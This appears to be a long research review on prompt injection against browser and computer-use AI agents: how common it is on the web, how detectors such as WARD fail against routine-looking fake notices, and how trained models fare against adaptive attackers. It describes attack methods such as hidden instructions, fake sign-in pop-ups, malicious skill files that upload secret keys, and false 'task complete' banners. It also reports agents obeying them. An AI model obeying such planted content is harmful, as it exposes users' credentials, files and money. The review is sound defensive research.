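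Few of these injections resemble the ones in benchmarks. In 1.8% of them, a stranger had planted a malicious review or comment, which is the standard scenario. Another 17.6% were in material that a site hosts for others, such as job advertisements. The site's own operator was responsible for the remaining 80.6%, whereas the attacker in WASP has much less control over the site.

The aims of the injections differ as well. Khodayari and colleagues added injections from two other search services, for a total of 15,387. More than half were meant to disrupt any AI system that read the page, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Thousands were meant to stop AI systems from reusing the site's content or to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, which is the goal in EIA, ARLAS and DMAST.

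About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. Half were in HTTP headers, which are information that a server sends along with a page. An agent that reads the accessibility tree or a screenshot would not normally receive these headers. The on-screen notices and pop-ups common in benchmarks were rare, and only 236 injections were confirmed as visible. BrowseSafe's developers found hidden text the easiest kind of injection to detect, which suggests that benchmarks built on visible attacks use injections that are harder to detect than the ones agents usually meet.

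However, Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases that openly tell a model to abandon its task, which helps explain why almost all the injections they found did so. Their search would have missed subtler wording, most other languages and any text inside images. Common Crawl also has little content from behind logins. The commercial agent's data in *BrowseSafe++* differs somewhat, with frequent fake policy updates and fake verification requests. In about a quarter of that benchmark's pages, the injection and the page share no language.

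Google searched Common Crawl in a similar way for its 2026 report *AI threats in the wild*. It found pranks, attempts at search promotion, efforts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of malicious injections, most of them crude. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be from a very small number.

A search that doesn't depend on wording also found few attacks. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub for text that people can't see but AI agents receive. Among 142.7 million issues, code proposals and comments, they found 2,281 hidden messages to AI agents. Two-thirds were from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks. But these attacks were more carefully aimed than most injections in Common Crawl. Over half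 targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort, review or test contributions, and about a fifth named the target's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied it. GitHub is also the kind of site that WASP imitates, so WASP's threat model looks more realistic than it would from the Common Crawl figures alone.

### How dangerous the real ones are

Most injections found in the wild don't work on current models. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, in four page formats, and the models obeyed in 1.6% of 5,200 trials. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models with simulated tools. Four never obeyed, and the smallest obeyed eight. But Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer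 in 22 of the 43 cases, so it didn't do the legitimate work either. Neither experiment involved an agent carrying out a long task on a website.

*BrowseSafe++* reports that its real injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. After an automated attacker revised them using feedback from the target agent, they succeeded in 79% of cases on average. A defence that stops every attack now on the public web may therefore have faced only weak ones, so its success is little evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

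Because real injections are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. If WARD's false alarm rate of 0.25% on WebArena held on the public web, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms per million pages. At eight injected pages per million, that is roughly 300 false alarms for each real injection, even if WARD caught every injection. The true ratio could be lower, because agents don't visit pages at random and Khodayari and colleagues found higher injection rates on some job and shopping sites. This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks where half the pages are harmful.

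### The missing test on live sites

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of a defence on live websites, in which the same agent does the same tasks with and without the defence while exposed to attacks. Existing work covers parts of such a test. WARD's developers used recorded pages from real sites, BrowseSafe++ contains real injections, Hashmi and colleagues used a real browser, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined commercial browser agents.

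A university team would have to wait a very long time for natural attacks. At eight injected pages per million, an agent that reads thirty pages per task would meet one about every 4,000 tasks, and most of those injections wouldn't threaten the task. A company with a widely used agent would see many more. The BrowseSafe++ team found more than 58,000 injected pages in one agent's traffic in just over a year. Such a company could compare defences on the attacks its agent already meets, provided it also checked a random sample of the pages that raised no alarm.

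## Do detectors catch attacks unlike their training data?

Agents currently face mostly crude attacks, so a company that compared defences on its own traffic would mostly be testing them against those. To find out how a detector handles more sophisticated attacks, researchers have to supply kinds that it wasn't trained on. *WAInjectBench* did this in October 2025 with ten detectors, none of which had been trained on attacks against web agents.

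### Attacks that give no instruction

The test material came from six published attacks, including those in EIA, WASP and VPI-Bench. Two people read all 991 malicious passages and marked 601 as containing explicit instructions to the agent. The other 390 are meant to steer the agent through context, for example with a form field that seems to belong on the page.

EIA allows the fairest comparison because it has passages with and without instructions, all meant to steal personal data. Together, the five text detectors caught all 62 EIA passages with an instruction and none of the 186 without one. Across all the attacks, they caught 17 of the 390 passages without an instruction (4%).

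The text detectors also missed attacks that contained an explicit instruction. They caught 74% of these passages outside pop-ups, but only 3 of the 216 in pop-ups, where other text surrounds the instruction. GPT-4o did much better with screenshots, catching 75% of the pop-ups, 93% of the WASP attacks and 94% of the VPI-Bench attacks. But it missed every screenshot from WebInject, an attack that changes pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

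Counting an alarm from any of the five image detectors as a detection raised recall on WebInject to 13%. This also flagged 17% of harmless screenshots, so an alarm was not evidence of this attack.

These figures probably understate what a current model can detect, because GPT-4o is old and GPT-5.4 flagged every EIA page in WARD's tests. The reliance on explicit instructions is harder to dismiss. Rewriting the WASP passages to keep the attacker's aim but remove the explicit instruction cut recall from 70% to 36% for a text detector based on GPT-4o.

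### What detectors learn from their training sets

*WAInjectBench* includes a small test of whether training detectors on web attacks helps. A text classifier trained on half of the WASP passages caught 90% of the other half, having caught none before training, but it still caught none of the passages from any other attack. An image classifier sometimes did better. Training it on EIA screenshots also helped it recognise WASP and VPI-Bench attacks. But the versions that transferred well also raised more false alarms, and one flagged 20% of harmless screenshots.

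Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, offers an explanation for this kind of failure. Fomin gathered 105,000 text samples from 18 collections and trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity as the model read them. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious sample above a random harmless one, was 0.996 when the training and test samples came from the same collections. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each test collection out of training.

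Six of the collections contained only malicious samples and five contained only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising which collection a sample came from. A second classifier identified the collection correctly 96.6% of the time. Several standard remedies, including adversarial training, failed to close the gap. Many of Fomin's samples are harmful requests from users instead of injections in web pages, so the size of the gap may differ for web-page detectors, but they can also learn to recognise the collection instead of the attack.

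A new format can also make detectors flag harmless text. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), changes of format mostly raised false alarms, whereas the main problem in *WAInjectBench* was missed attacks. Liu found that a detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose poorly predicted its rate on the output of software tools.

Liu also found that some detectors transferred fairly well. Two built for untrusted content reaching agents caught more than 70% of the injections on both of Liu's agent benchmarks, with almost no false alarms. Training a detector on inputs like those it will screen clearly helps. WARD's developers went further by pairing each harmful insertion with a harmless one. WARD was therefore a good candidate for a detector that had learned something general about attacks on web pages.

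### Notices that hide their purpose

Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Utah, tested WARD and other defences on the AdaptiveVPI benchmark in November 2026. They built mock pages on screenshots of ten real sites, including Amazon, Booking, the BBC and Walmart. They placed an everyday notice over each screenshot, such as a check that the visitor is human or a prompt to sign in again. The user's tasks were also ordinary, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television.

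Nothing in the notice mentions a harmful aim. Its button either downloads a malicious file, opens a fake sign-in form or opens a page that asks for permission. The destination is in the page's code but not in the screenshot. Zhang and colleagues combined ten sites, six notices and three outcomes to make 180 pages for each of two types of agent, or 360 in total. A browser-use agent receives the screenshot and a list of the elements it can click, while a computer-use agent receives only the screenshot. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

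The benchmark records how far each attack gets before the defence raises an alarm. The stages are the agent reaching the attacker's page (*diversion*), interacting with it (*engagement*) and completing the harmful action (*compromise*). Compromise means the agent requests the file, types into the sign-in form or grants the permission. The download attacks have no attacker's page, so they count only towards compromise.

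The fixed attacks use the same six notices against every defence. The adaptive attacker is a language model that sees a description of the defence and the defence's responses. It can revise the page's wording and appearance over up to ten rounds, but it can't change the harmful outcome. The table gives compromise rates, each from 540 runs.

| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed → adaptive | Computer-use agent, fixed → adaptive |
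|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| WARD, smaller version | 88.7% → 95.4% | 92.0% → 96.3% |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| Warnings in the agent's prompt (three versions) | 89–94% → 95–97% | 97–99% → 99% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |

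WARD barely helped even against the fixed notices. Its larger version lowered the compromise rate from 89.3% to 87.0% for the browser-use agent, and its smaller version made no difference for the computer-use agent. Three detectors from *WAInjectBench* flagged none of the fixed pages.

A faulty setup is an unlikely explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also ran the same defences on VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which state the attacker's goal openly. On those pages, SnapGuard, DeAction and both versions of WARD each cut the browser-use agent's compromise rate from 35.1% to zero. WARD also cut the computer-use agent's rate from 82.7% to zero on pop-ups that offered a download. The perfect scores that WARD's developers reported therefore hold for open instructions but not for a notice that looks routine.

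SnapGuard appeared to be the best defence against the fixed notices largely by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from its check for unusually smooth images, which plain areas of the test pages triggered. Once the attacker could see SnapGuard's reports, the browser-use agent's compromise rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6%.

DeAction did best against the adaptive attacker on the browser-use agent. It often blocked clicks on notices about notifications or browser extensions because the user hadn't asked for either. However, it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with that agent, and in 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. Zhang and colleagues ran DeAction on Qwen3-VL-8B instead of its original model and ended each run at the first blocked action. In DeAction's original tests, agents could try again after a block, which helped them finish their tasks.

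Some adaptive rates in the table are higher than the rate with no defence because the adaptive attacker was also learning to persuade the agent, while the undefended figures come only from the fixed notices. A fairer comparison tests the adapted pages on another agent, with and without the detector. Pages that had succeeded against the larger WARD compromised a browser-use agent running on Gemma-4-12B in 83.6% of runs without WARD and 80.1% with it. The same method worked against other defences, so an attacker doesn't need to experiment on its target agent.

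The three levels also show when an attack failed for some reason other than the detector. Without any defence, the browser-use agent reached the attacker's page in every run that had one, but in 15% of those runs it did nothing there. The share was the same with the detectors that never raised an alarm.

### Retraining WARD on the new notices

Zhang and colleagues then trained the larger WARD on their attack pages. Compromise fell to zero for both types of agent, but false alarms increased on harmless versions of the pages, which they made by replacing each notice with a legitimate one and removing the malicious outcome. The false alarm rate on these pages rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent.

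| | Computer-use agent, before → after | Browser-use agent, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise on the attack pages | 91.5% → 0% | 87.0% → 0% |
| False alarms on the harmless versions | 1.1% → 38.9% | 1.1% → 76.7% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench | 0% → 45.6% | 0% → 42.1% |

The VPI-Bench pop-ups in the last row weren't harmless copies of the new attacks, so WARD had apparently become suspicious of pop-ups in general, which its original training set was designed to prevent. Zhang and colleagues don't mention adding harmless notices to the retraining data or keeping some attack pages back for the test. Retraining with harmless notices might therefore produce fewer false alarms, and the zero compromise rate might not hold on new notices.

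### The limit set by a detector's inputs

Better training can help only if harmful and harmless pages differ in the input the detector receives. Two sign-in notices can have the same words and design even though one is genuine and the other leads to a thief's form. If the detector doesn't receive the button's destination, the two notices are identical inputs, and it will flag both with the same probability. If all harmful and harmless pages matched in this way, recall would equal the false alarm rate, however large the detector or its training set.

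Real pages usually overlap only in part. Let $P(x)$ be the share of harmful pages that give the detector input $x$, and $Q(x)$ the share of harmless pages that do. If the detector flags input $x$ with probability $\phi(x)$, then

$$\text{recall} - \text{false alarm rate} = \sum_x \phi(x)\,[P(x) - Q(x)]$$

This difference is largest when the detector flags every input that is more common among harmful pages and nothing else. Its value is then the total variation distance between the two distributions:

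$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 when the inputs from harmful and harmless pages have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. Any detector's recall can exceed its false alarm rate by at most this distance.

Suppose a detector can only use whether a notice sounds urgent, and that 60% of harmful notices and 40% of genuine ones do. Flagging every urgent notice gives 60% recall and a 40% false alarm rate. This gap of 20 percentage points is the largest possible, because the total variation distance is 0.2. To reach 95% recall, the detector would also have to flag seven-eighths of the non-urgent notices, which would raise its false alarm rate to 92.5%.

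*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes the same limit for detectors of AI-written text, where the total variation distance (TV) shrinks as AI writing becomes more like human writing. More samples can help, but the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows with $1/TV^2$. At a distance of 0.2, that means on the order of 25 samples, while an agent might see a fake sign-in notice only once.

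On the web, the attacker also chooses $P$. An attacker who copies genuine notices more closely reduces the distance, and retraining the detector on those copies doesn't increase it again.

WARD most likely never receives a link's destination, because Cao and colleagues first reduce each page's HTML to its text and tag names, which don't include it. In AdaptiveVPI, the destination is the clearest difference between a harmful button and a genuine one. Giving the detector the destination, along with information about which sites the user trusts, could increase the distance between the two in a way that more training pages can't.

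The retraining results don't show that WARD had reached its limit. The harmless notices were worded differently from the harmful ones, so a better detector could have told at least some of them apart. The retrained WARD could already tell some apart. It raised an alarm in time on every attack that would otherwise have succeeded, but flagged fewer than half of the harmless notices shown to the computer-use agent. An attacker could remove the difference in wording by copying a genuine notice exactly.

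### How many alarms would be real

As the counts of injections on the public web suggested, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of pages that are malicious, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

WARD's results on its own test pages and on WebArena are close to a recall of 99.6% and a false alarm rate of 0.25%. If 1 page in 10,000 were malicious, a detector with those rates would catch nearly all of the 100 malicious pages in a million, but it would also flag about 2,500 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 26 alarms would be real.

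The assumed attack rate is high, about twelve times the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Improving recall would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, because the detector already catches almost every attack. If 1 page in 10,000 is malicious, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a twenty-fifth of WARD's, for half of the alarms to be real.

Retraining of the kind Zhang and colleagues tried would raise the false-alarm rate. If 2% of harmless pages carried a notice like theirs, the retrained WARD's false alarms on those pages alone would add 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate. If 1 page in 10,000 were malicious, the share of alarms that are real would then fall from 4% to 1% or less.

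A published false alarm rate can also understate how often harmless pages would be blocked, if it counts passages rather than pages. The five text detectors in *WAInjectBench*, used together, wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. The pages these came from had an average of 6.7 such passages each, and one false alarm is enough to block a page. If the errors were independent, the combined detectors would block about 15.5% of harmless pages.

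Searches of the public web have run into the base-rate problem. When Google first looked for familiar injection phrases in Common Crawl, most matches were harmless pages, such as research papers and security articles that discuss injections. Google had a language model and then human reviewers sort them. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 43% of their 27,860 phrase matches in Common Crawl as injections. Harmless pages therefore often contain the words a detector looks for, but these searches used simple phrase matching, so they don't show how often a trained detector would be wrong.

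A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In the example above, an alarm raises the chance that a page is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 26, which is enough to justify a slower second check. Stopping the agent at every alarm would be much harder to justify, because it would interrupt the agent needlessly about 25 times for each real attack it caught.

### What WARD's developers could reply

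Cao and colleagues could argue that AdaptiveVPI tests WARD outside its purpose, since they built WARD for attacks with a visible intent. They also instruct the model to treat extra interface elements as harmless unless they are meant to control the agent unsafely, and a routine sign-in notice fits that description. They could call the fake version phishing (a page that imitates a trustworthy one to steal information) and leave it to tools that check web addresses. This is a fair defence of WARD's design, but it doesn't help a user whose agent gives away a password.

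Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can display a pop-up over the page, for example through an advertising slot. An attacker who can only post a review or a comment, as in WASP, couldn't do this. The results therefore apply mainly to sites with intrusive advertising, a dishonest owner or a security breach.

The mock pages probably made the agents easier to compromise. The site behind each notice was only a picture, and the notice had a single button, so the agent had little else to act on. The measure of compromise is also broad, since typing any text into the fake sign-in form counts, even if it isn't a real password. But neither point explains why WARD raised so few alarms, because WARD classifies the page, not the agent's response to it.

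The choice of agents is a more serious limit on what the compromise rates can show. The three models that Zhang and colleagues tested have between 8 and 30 billion parameters, and none is a leading commercial system. A more capable agent might have refused to type a password or download a file. The study also didn't include any agent trained to resist injections, such as those from ARLAS or DMAST, so it can't show how often such an agent would have pressed the button.

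## Do trained agents resist attackers they have not met?

The companies behind the leading models train them to resist injections and now report that very few injections succeed. These figures are reassuring only if the training also works against attackers that were not part of it.

### Training on attacks prepared in advance

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported the worst results for trained defences. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored its attacks to twelve published defences and put few limits on computing power. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

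Three of the defences trained the model itself. Meta SecAlign let 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeed but 96% of the adaptive ones, and StruQ failed in every case the team tried. The third, Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks rather than injections, also failed every time.

When He and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign on Qwen3-4B, their six adaptive methods succeeded in only 12.5% of runs. But adaptive attackers vary widely in strength, so a defence that withstands one may still fail against another with more time and computing power.

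Nasr and colleagues compare these defences with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Training gave real protection there only when the attacks kept improving as the model learned, and only against the kinds of attack used. ARLAS and other co-trained agents meet the first condition, but none of them was among the twelve defences. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a fixed training set, but they don't settle whether co-training works. In the best evidence so far on co-trained web agents, Hashmi and colleagues' test with Kimi-K3, training helped, but the agent still failed most tasks under attack.

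### No successes in 140 browser runs

By contrast, a later study, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), reports that two leading commercial models of early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, resisted every multi-step attack in 140 browser runs.

Saban built eight small websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, and wrote the attacks by hand. Some imitated attacks from published papers, including WASP. The full benchmark has 793 runs, but 564 of them tested two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on single-step tasks. Between 6% and 7% of the attacks on those models succeeded, nearly always because the model stopped early after reading a false notice that the task was already done. These results show that the software can detect a successful attack, which makes the result of zero successful attacks on the newer models more believable.

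Saban also changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. One version gave no safety guidance, and another told the agent to follow any instructions it saw on the page. Sonnet 4.6 still resisted the attacks and finished its task in all 24 runs, as Sonnet 4 had done in an earlier set of 24. Saban concludes that the resistance lies in the models' weights. That is reasonable for these two Claude models, though each version of the prompt had only six runs per model. The test did not include GPT-5.4.

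The count of zero successful attacks in 140 runs depends on leaving out one task. In two runs of that task, one for each of the newer models, the agent stopped early after a banner told it that the task was complete. Saban excluded the task because its stored answer, a bank balance, no longer matched the page. A wrong stored answer makes it impossible to score whether the agent finished the task, but it doesn't explain why the agent obeyed the banner. Including the task gives two successful attacks in 158 runs, or 1.3%, which is arguably the fairer result. Both totals include a few control runs without an attack, four of them among the 140.

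The attackers were also weak by the standards of Nasr and colleagues. Saban could only approximate most published attacks from descriptions, because their original wording has never been released. An automated search failed in all 100 runs, but it had only five attempts at each combination of task and attack, and the whole experiment cost about $10. Saban accepts that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning might succeed, and asks readers not to cite the benchmark as evidence that these agents are safe in deployment.

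Some of the apparent resistance may also be what Evtimov and colleagues called "security through incompetence", where an attack fails because the agent isn't capable enough to carry it out. In one part of the study, GPT-5.4 ran out of steps in all ten of its email tasks, so we can't tell much from those runs about what it would have done with more steps.

### What 140 failed attacks can rule out

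A series of failures limits how high the true success rate can be, but the limit is looser than "0 of 140" suggests. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of 140 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{140}$. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 2.5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/140} \approx 2.6\%$$

At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

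$$1 - (1 - 0.026)^{100} \approx 93\%$$

This is the pessimistic end of the range. If the true rate were 0.1%, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But 140 runs are too few to distinguish that rate from one high enough to matter. At a true rate of 1%, all 140 attacks would fail about a quarter of the time, yet an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To show that this chance is below 5%, a tester would need about 7,200 attacked runs without a single success.

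Counting the two excluded runs raises the upper limit to 4.5% and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts to 99%.

A hundred attempts is not many on the web, where a planted review is a new attempt each time an agent reads it. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Copies of the same review tend to succeed or fail together, so repetition helps the attacker less than the formula implies. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula implies. The 140 runs weren't independent either, since the attacks based on published papers all used the same two tasks.

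### The same models in coding tasks

Saban then tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as coding agents. These agents can load a skill file, which is a document of instructions and commands for one kind of job. A developer might download a skill file from a marketplace or get it from a colleague. Saban wrote skill files that included a harmful step, such as uploading a project's secret keys. The most effective kind succeeded in all 40 runs against Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4.

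Results varied a lot between kinds of skill file. Two of the three kinds Saban tried on Sonnet 4.6 never succeeded in 80 runs. Against GPT-5.4, six kinds succeeded in 67% of runs on average. The release contains 54 of these attack methods, so the averages depend heavily on which ones Saban chose to run.

Saban's explanation is that developers have trained hardest on the browser, the setting that researchers test most. Nobody outside the companies can check this because the training data is secret. Another possible explanation is that a model may have learned to ignore instructions in web pages, which doesn't help when its job includes following a document. A developer loads a skill file so that the agent will follow it, whereas a shopper doesn't expect the agent to obey a review. Saban replies that in both cases the user is honest and a stranger wrote the text. That is true, but the agent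 has much more reason to trust the skill file.

Either explanation is a problem for web agents, because some web tasks also require an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. For example, an agent returning a faulty chair has to follow the shop's returns procedure. If the agent resists attacks only by ignoring instructions in pages, it may be weakest on tasks like this one.

Resistance can also differ between more similar settings. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of one of Anthropic's later system cards, reports that single attack attempts against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 12% to 14% of the time in the company's tests of agents that operate a whole computer. In Anthropic's browser test, the success rate against the same model was 1.29%, even though attackers had several attempts. The two tests used different attacks, so the setting may explain only part of the gap.

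When Saban ran Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on pages from VPI-Bench, the agents began to do what the attacker wanted in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups, but in 5 of 20 with malicious emails or chat messages. In most of those cases, a login page would have stopped them from finishing. The samples are small, but the results fit WARD's experiments, where training on one kind of attack did not fully protect against another.

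### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI trains its production models against attackers that also learn. The attacker it built for Atlas in 2025 could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI can also give the attacker techniques seen in real attacks, so the next version of the agent trains against them. The company still regards prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", like scams aimed at people.

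In July 2026, OpenAI described a more powerful attacker in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The company trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. Training starts from ordinary agent tasks, each paused when the agent is about to read outside content. GPT-Red may then rewrite one part of that content, such as a website's text, or a banner or comment in a screenshot. Like the Atlas attacker, it can test drafts before choosing a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that alter anything a real outsider couldn't control. GPT-Red earns a reward if the agent carries out the harmful goal, and the agent earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.

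An attacker that trains against one agent can settle on a single trick, as also happened in the early RETA experiments. Wallace and colleagues saw this too, so they trained GPT-Red against many different agents at once, which made it look for each one's particular weakness. In a test with nine agents, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacks were varied. They also ran a smaller experiment with instructions typed into a chat, in which agents trained against an attacker that kept learning were more resistant on new tests than agents trained against a frozen one.

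OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The tests of that model differ in what was new to it.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and attacks on unfamiliar sets of tasks | Stronger attacks or new tasks | Resisted over 50%, and up to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | Scenarios and goals | Under 4% attack success |
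| Human-written attacks from the same competition | Attackers | No successes, after correcting one grading error |

The first row is the best evidence that the resistance generalises. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left coding agents out of the injection training, and the model still resisted more than half of the attacks in that setting. This partly answers Saban, since some resistance carried over to a setting with no injection training. But that resistance was far from complete, even allowing for grading errors, which kept some scores below 100%.

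None of these tests uses an attacker that is both new to the model and able to adapt. GPT-Red adapts, but GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks, so the figure of under 4% has the same weakness as CoER's 0.2% against its own attacker. The human attackers were new to the model, but they wrote their attacks for earlier models and couldn't revise them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), also reports a much lower figure of 0.05%, but only for instructions that a user types directly, not those on web pages.

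GPT-Red has trained less on attacks that use images or unfold over several exchanges. Web agents can face both.

GPT-Red's results suggest that weak attackers can miss many working attacks. In the competition's scenarios, it found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human attackers found one in 13%. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on an agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

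People can still find attacks that automated methods miss. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together defeated every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's comparison, because Nasr and colleagues counted the participants as successful if any one of them succeeded, whereas OpenAI averaged over attacks. GPT-Red is also a much stronger attacker than the automated search of 2025.

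### Anthropic's browser results

Anthropic has published browser results for a series of models over about a year. In August 2025, when the company began a trial of its Claude for Chrome extension, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of its tests. Jeffrey's *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* reports that new safeguards reduced this to 11.2%. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", called the remaining rate "catastrophic". Attack success rates in Anthropic's later results are much lower.

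| Model | Attack success in the browser | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.36% | Several attempts per scenario |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29% | Several attempts per scenario |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% (1 of 148) | No added safeguards |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | No added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | No added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% of 129 scenarios | Added safeguards on |

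The drop from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, which Saban quotes from Anthropic's card, is the most informative because the test was the same for both models. The rate fell nearly fortyfold in one generation, which is too much to be chance and fits Saban's own failure to hijack Sonnet 4.6. The rest of the series is harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 came out a month after the Chrome trial began, yet its rate was twice the trial's, presumably because Anthropic had made the test harder.

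The figures for the newest models are too close together to rank them. One success in 148 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%, and no successes in 129 with a rate of up to 2.8%. Without safeguards, Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5 in this test by only three or four scenarios.

Opus 5's perfect score depends on more than training. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that the score applies only in products with a feature called Auto Mode. One layer of this feature scans incoming content for injections, and another blocks dangerous actions. For a developer who uses the model without these layers, the relevant figure is 3.7%.

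In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 did at least as well as its predecessor, Fable 5, in all its injection tests, including those in the browser. The model's *System Card* (2026) also has results from a benchmark that changes over time, which help show how quickly a test can become too easy.

### Better agents or easier tests

A falling attack success rate can mean that agents have improved, that the attacks have become outdated, or both. OpenAI acknowledges the problem of outdated attacks, saying that its latest models score so close to the maximum on commonly used tests that the tests no longer separate good models from better ones. On several of OpenAI's own tests for browsing and developer tools, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 97% of attacks.

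Testing the same model against updated attacks is one way to separate the two explanations. Gray Swan, a security company, runs regular public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It turns the most effective entries into a benchmark with help from British and American government institutes and the developers. The 2026 version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, but has no separate category for browsers.

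The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in the given number of attempts. The last column comes from The Decoder and the others from Anthropic.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 2.8% |

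The older benchmark made Opus 5 and Fable 5 look safer than they were. Their attack success rates more than doubled when the benchmark changed, although the models were the same. Some of the rise could come from other changes to the test, such as the filters Anthropic now runs it with, which send some requests to an older model. But those filters didn't noticeably change Fable 5.1's results, so the 670 new attacks are the likelier cause.

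The models have also improved. Fable 5.1 faced the same updated attacks as Opus 5 and did almost five times better over 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2%, and most fell between 24% and 53%. Those models may have had different safeguards, but differences this large are unlikely to come from the test alone.

Fable 5.1's results can also be used to check the earlier calculation about repeated attempts. Attackers succeeded in 5 of 7,124 individual runs, or 0.07%. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 1.05% of the time, which is close to the reported 1.0%. For Opus 5 the same calculation gives 5.8%, somewhat above the actual 4.8%, so its failures were more concentrated in particular scenarios. Even a low rate can produce successes when there are many attempts, as in Anthropic's example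 of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If a thousand different attacks each had a 0.07% chance, at least one would succeed about half the time.

Over 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in tool use. Many web agents also work from screenshots, so the 4.1% is probably a better guide than the average to how well they would resist attacks.

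Even the updated benchmark is weak evidence of how a model would fare against an attacker who targets it specifically. Models that were attacked in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports only models that the participants didn't attack, which makes the comparison fairer. As a result, Fable 5.1 faced attacks written for other models. Its 1.0% measures how well those attacks carry over, and a competition aimed at Fable 5.1 would probably produce a higher figure.

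OpenAI's perfect score against human attackers has the same problem. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack from a competition held in late 2025, but nobody had designed those attacks for it, and Gray Swan has since collected newer ones.

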